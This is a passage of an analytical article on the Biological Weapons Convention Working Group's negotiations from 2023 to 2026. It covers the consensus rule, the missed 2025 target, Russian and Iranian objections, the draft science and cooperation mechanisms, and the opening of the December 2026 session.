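Paragraph 10 offers a similar compromise on the old group's papers. The Working Group is to take account of earlier work to strengthen the Convention, "without prejudice to any decision or position", so delegations can draw on the protocol talks without endorsing the resulting drafts. In CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023), Guthrie doubted that governments would now repeat some of the compromises in the 2001 texts, but thought many of the working papers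 were still useful, including South Africa's on how to tell a deliberate outbreak from a natural one.

By August 2025, only a few delegations still suggested starting from the old material. Meyer had served in Brazil's disarmament delegation in Geneva during the final stages of the protocol talks, and in December 2024 he reminded the group that states were still far apart on many fundamental issues when those talks ended. His October draft nevertheless repeats the protective clause in the mandate for the proposed verification group.

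### One broad package under consensus

Paragraph 11 requires the group to work by consensus. Because the group is negotiating seven topics and two mechanisms, governments can trade concessions in one area for gains in another. A country with little interest in verification may accept talks on it in return for laboratory support, and a donor may fund that support in return for a science committee. In February 2026 Guthrie found that no delegate he spoke to thought the package mainly favoured their own side. All of them could name something they would have left out but would accept as part of a deal.

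A narrower mandate might never have passed, because a group on science or verification alone would have offered little to governments that put Article X first. In August 2026, Bencini told the Working Group that the conference's main achievement had been to break a 21-year deadlock and put verification back on the agenda. The conference did so by including verification in a list of topics that offered something to almost every government.

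The drawback is that an objection to one part can delay all the others. Delegations work on the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so they accept individual paragraphs only provisionally and may withdraw their support if the whole report fails. A quarrel over sanctions can therefore delay a science committee that almost every government wants. Iran argued in August 2025 that all parts of the mandate deserved equal treatment. This puts pressure on other delegations to include something on every topic, and each addition gives them more text to agree on.

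A long agenda also gives a reluctant government more chances to use up time. During the December 2025 session, Russia spoke more often than any other delegation. Guthrie could not tell whether it was trying to improve the report or use up time. Meyer adopted a Canadian suggestion to drop any amendment that only one delegation supported, and said that "consensus here is not a veto". Dropping these amendments speeds up the drafting, but a single government can still reject the final report.

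The consensus rule had also helped end the protocol talks in 2001, although some delegates wanted to continue without the United States. Guthrie wondered how many of the delegates now defending the rule knew what their predecessors had said about it then. By August 2026 a few delegates were privately asking whether another forum would work better. Guthrie thought the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be an obvious choice. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so there would be no second mechanism to balance against scientific advice. But developing countries would lose the part of the bargain that matters most to them.

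The case against tying the topics together is stronger than the case against having so many. Paragraph 8 does not require governments to accept or reject all the measures at once. They have largely imposed that condition on themselves, which is understandable because supporters of a science mechanism would have less reason to make concessions on cooperation once they had the mechanism.

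## Did the Working Group finish by the end of 2025, and was a Special Conference called?

The Working Group did not finish by the end of 2025. States parties had also not called a Special Conference by 7 December 2026, when the group's tenth and last scheduled session opened. Delegations were still negotiating the report at that point. The delay did not break any rule, but it meant the science and cooperation mechanisms could not start before the Tenth Review Conference in 2027.

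### The target date and the meeting days

In paragraph 12 of the United Nations Final Document, the conference allocated the group fifteen days a year for substantive meetings from 2023 to 2026. It also urged the group to finish as soon as possible, "preferably before the end of 2025". Since that date was only a preference, the real limit was the total of 60 meeting days, 15 of which would remain after 2025.

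The conference said it had to balance ambition against limited money and staff. Sixty days is little time for seven topics and two mechanisms. The verification group that delegations now want to create would have 80 days between Review Conferences for one topic.

Many delegates had a symbolic reason for preferring 2025, which was the centenary of the Geneva Protocol and the fiftieth anniversary of the Biological Weapons Convention coming into force.

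Paragraph 13 set the dates for the first year, and the annual Meeting of States Parties was to choose the rest. Lentzos's count of 17 meeting days in 2023 includes two days in March that the group spent on organisation, which the table leaves out. The shares of agreed text are figures given by the chair and the secretariat, as Guthrie reported in CBW Events.

| Period | Substantive days | Running total | State of the work at the end |
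|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 15 | First discussions of the topics |
| 2024 | 15 | 30 | Draft decision on the two mechanisms, halted by Russia |
| 2025 | 15 | 45 | About half of the draft report agreed |
| February 2026 | 5 | 50 | 75 per cent agreed, formally or informally |
| August 2026 | 5 | 55 | 93.5 per cent agreed, formally or informally |
| December 2026 | 5 | 60 | Session opened on 7 December |

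Under paragraph 16, the group must adopt its report by consensus "at the completion of its work". The report then goes to the Tenth Review Conference, which must meet by the end of 2027, or to an earlier Special Conference if states parties request one.

### Who can call a Special Conference

Paragraph 16 refers to a procedure that the Third Review Conference adopted in 1991. That conference set up the VEREX group of government experts to study verification. It also decided that states parties would hold a conference on the experts' report if a majority of them asked the depositary governments for one. The depositaries are the United Kingdom, the United States and Russia, which hold the treaty's official records. At the end of 2024, the Convention had 187 states parties, so a majority was 94.

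States parties have used the procedure once. After the VEREX experts reported in 1993, a majority asked for a conference, which met in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group.

A majority of governments could have called a Special Conference in Geneva over one country's objection, but that country could still have blocked any decision there. Guthrie pointed out in CBW Events that, following past practice, a Special Conference could not conclude anything without consensus.

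### The proposal for 2025

During 2024, a proposal to hold a Special Conference in 2025 gained what Guthrie called substantial momentum. The conference would have adopted the two mechanisms while the Working Group continued its other work. Delegations had already discussed both mechanisms at length, and several Friends of the Chair, diplomats who lead work on particular topics, had been drafting text. Frederico Meyer had taken over as chair that year when his Brazilian colleague Flávio Damico moved to another post. On 8 December 2024, during the group's fifth session, Meyer circulated a draft decision for a Special Conference to adopt.

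Russia stopped it on the session's second-to-last evening by stating an interpretation of the group's mandate that the supporters did not share. The disruption was so serious that delegates did not even try to adopt a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025). Such reports usually list little more than dates, participants and documents.

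The supporters set out their own interpretation in a working paper for the Meeting of States Parties, which had 39 sponsors, most of them European. The others included the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Samoa and Timor-Leste. No African or Latin American government sponsored the paper, although this does not mean that they agreed with Russia. Guthrie wrote that the vast majority of states parties did not share the Russian view. The 39 sponsors were well short of the 94 governments needed to request a conference.

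Russia's objection probably rested on paragraph 16, which can reasonably be read to mean that the group adopts its report when its work is complete and a Special Conference then considers that report. On that reading, the group could not send two mechanisms ahead while it was still negotiating verification and the other topics. The supporters could point to paragraphs 18 and 19, in which the conference asked for recommendations on each mechanism without tying them to the rest of the report. Paragraph 16 also did not stop the group from agreeing to work in stages, and any majority could use the 1991 procedure.

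Guthrie thought Iran's objections over the years had been about substance, whereas Russia appeared to be using procedural objections to prevent substantive discussion. He admitted that outsiders had no clear indication of what either government wanted from the Convention.

CBW Events judged that the sixth session, in August 2025, was probably the last chance to decide on a Special Conference, since a later conference would fall so close to the Tenth Review Conference that it would offer little advantage. In theory, a Special Conference could have postponed the Review Conference, which would have left more time between the two.

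### How the group missed the target

Meyer still hoped to finish in December 2025. The seventh session had five days to agree on a 29-page draft. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned delegates on the first day that failure would probably delay implementation until 2028 at the earliest.

The delegates read the draft paragraph by paragraph and set aside whatever they could not settle quickly. On the third day they spent six hours in plenary and advanced by about a page and a half. When the session closed at 5.49 pm on Friday, they had reached the top of page 21. They had agreed on about half the text and had not begun the annex on the science mechanism. Some delegates had wanted to keep a sentence telling a proposed new body to finish its work as soon as possible, but Meyer said he would delete it "as a matter of honour" if they missed their own deadline.

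CBW Events blamed a few delegations for most of the lost time, and Iran in particular for repeatedly proposing amendments that nobody had supported in earlier sessions. Guthrie also noticed that some delegates treated the report as a description of current policy and others as a list of decisions. Delegates had less reason to concentrate because a later conference would have to approve the text and would probably reopen it. The 15 days available in 2026 probably also reduced the pressure to finish.

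The Review Conference had made the annual Meeting of States Parties responsible for managing the programme, including its money and organisation, so the meeting should have been able to review progress. In 2023 and 2024, however, Russia objected to the arrangements for observers to take part, which prevented the meeting from adopting its rules of procedure. Without rules, it could do little except make the formal decisions needed for the next year's meetings.

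The same thing happened on 15 December 2025. The chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the meeting for consultations, which were meant to take 20 minutes but lasted 90. She then had to announce that the meeting would be purely procedural. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. The meeting closed that afternoon, two days early, after setting the dates for 2026. Meyer used the room and interpreters, for which states had already paid, to continue informal talks on the report. Belgium complained that its experts had gone home. Meyer suggested that they follow the talks online, but Russia blocked this because the talks were informal.

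### The sessions of 2026

The group met again for five days in February 2026. States parties took this time from the August session, cutting it from two weeks to one. Meyer limited delegates to three minutes for a first comment on a paragraph and two for a second. Delegations agreed to combine several existing and proposed databases of assistance into one online portal, and the share of agreed text rose from about 60 to 75 per cent. Meyer rejected Russia's suggestion that this was only a first reading, but acknowledged that the remaining quarter of the text "may be the most difficult parts".

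According to Guthrie in CBW Events, the delay also meant that most of the diplomats trained before the 2022 conference had moved to other posts. Several organisations had put considerable effort into teaching them how scientific advice works, but perhaps only a handful of the people in the room in February had received that training.

On the first day of the August session, Meyer wanted delegates to confirm in plenary the paragraphs they had already accepted in informal meetings, but someone objected to the first one. He asked why delegates were sent to informal talks if they would not stand by the results, then closed the day early and told them to consider whether "they want to be serious". Work went faster on the second day, and on the third he divided the main disputes among small groups. Delegations completed the section on confidence-building measures and settled almost all of the points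 that the proposed verification group would discuss.

By the end of the week they had agreed 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. The figure measures the length of the text and not its importance, and much of the remaining 6.5 per cent concerned who would have the power to take decisions:

- Whether the new bodies must work by consensus, and whether the annual Meeting of States Parties may take decisions about them. Meyer set both questions aside on the first day because positions were so far apart.
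- Part of the text on sanctions and restrictions on transfers. India and Norway led these talks, and a facilitator reported "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone".
- Who may pay into the cooperation fund, and whether donors should have a place in the small group that oversees it.
- How to choose the scientific experts, and whether the text should mention geographical and gender balance.

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the draft. Iran's main concern was still sanctions, and it also submitted a paper on prohibiting attacks on peaceful medical and biological facilities. Russia held to its earlier positions on Article VII and on declaring military laboratories abroad. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries met and announced that they would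 cooperate more closely in several forums, including the Convention. This could make it harder for the chair to win them over one at a time.

The United States had fewer disputes with the draft, but it was alone on some points. It opposed letting the cooperation fund accept money from donors that are not states parties, such as the European Union. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute if the EU could not. Guthrie found the American reasons unclear and suspected that national policy had changed. The United States was also the only delegation that did not accept the proposed wording on geographical balance among scientists, and it raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the verification section. It had been one of the more accommodating delegations in 2022, so Meyer could no longer assume that Iran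 and Russia were the only obstacles.

### The science mechanism in the draft

Delegations have now largely drafted the science mechanism, which has two main parts. The Review Group is open to experts from every state party, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts prepares the reports. This is essentially the structure that negotiators removed on the last night of the 2022 conference, with different names for the two bodies.

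Delegations have since worked out many of the details that the 2022 draft left open. In February 2026 they agreed to pay for the Reporting Committee's experts from the common budget, to which all states parties contribute. The experts are to act as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects. They would normally meet after 60 days' notice, but their members could agree to meet sooner.

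Some delegations had wanted the mechanism to report annually, while others had wanted only the five-yearly Review Conference to consider its results. In August they agreed that the Review Group would report to states parties every year and that the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. This would be a large improvement on the present arrangements.

If only a Review Conference can take decisions, a warning in the first year's report might wait four more years for a formal response, although governments could use the advice at home in the meantime. The Review Conference is also to appoint the mechanism's Reporting Committee, and in February delegates asked what would happen if it could not agree on the names. CBW Events noted a precedent from 2016, when the Review Conference could not agree on a programme of work and left the task to the next Meeting of States Parties.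 Governments that want to limit the annual meeting's powers may not accept that solution again.

The mechanism might also need renewal every five years. According to a United Nations transcript of the August session, Meyer read out a draft paragraph under which the Review Conference would review the mechanism's work and "decide on the renewal of its mandate". If renewal requires consensus, one government could end the mechanism by withholding its agreement. In February some delegates preferred that the mechanism continue until a Review Conference decided to close it. One government could then block closure but could not end the mechanism alone. The renewal rule may matter more to the mechanism's future than the size of its committee.

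Opening the August session, Meyer argued for urgency by citing reports that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He saw opportunities for medicine as well as a security problem, and warned of a gap between these capabilities and governments' ability to understand and control them.

### Did deferral reproduce the deadlock?

After the 2022 conference, Guthrie asked in CBW Events whether the Working Group would run into the same disagreements. It did, but after 55 days of substantive meetings, delegations had detailed drafts for both mechanisms, a plan for talks on verification and only a few sections still in dispute. In three weeks at the 2022 conference, they had failed to agree even on the outline of a science body.

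Deferring the decision gave delegations time to work out the details, but it did not remove the cause of the deadlock. A few governments still objected, partly for the same reasons as in 2022, and any of them could still reject the whole report. Deferring the decision again will be harder. Guthrie thought many states parties would refuse to spend another four years on a process that might produce nothing.

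Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, addressed the group in August 2026 on his last working day in Geneva. He praised its "huge progress" and called the two mechanisms a first step towards the solid institutions the Convention lacks. He was optimistic about December but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He said that states parties would then be back in 2021, not 2022, "because we are not going to repeat what we have done here".

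If the Working Group failed, diplomats could probably still return to some of its drafts, as they have returned to papers from the protocol talks. But governments have accepted the paragraphs only provisionally, so the 93.5 per cent would not bind anyone without a final report.

Even if the group succeeded in December, the mechanisms would not be created immediately. Meyer told the August session that the group might need to find ways for the Tenth Review Conference to put some measures into effect at once. Otherwise, the conference might only start a process that would not produce results until the Eleventh, in about 2032.

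The tenth session opened on 7 December with a video message from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that he said the Convention lacked a permanent body to assess science, a dedicated cooperation mechanism and a way to verify compliance. He warned that artificial intelligence and advances in biotechnology were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* quotes him urging delegates to "reach consensus on the report this week" and reports that he asked them to give the new mechanisms enough people and money.

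The session was due to end on 11 December. The Meeting of States Parties was to follow from 14 to 16 December and set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference.
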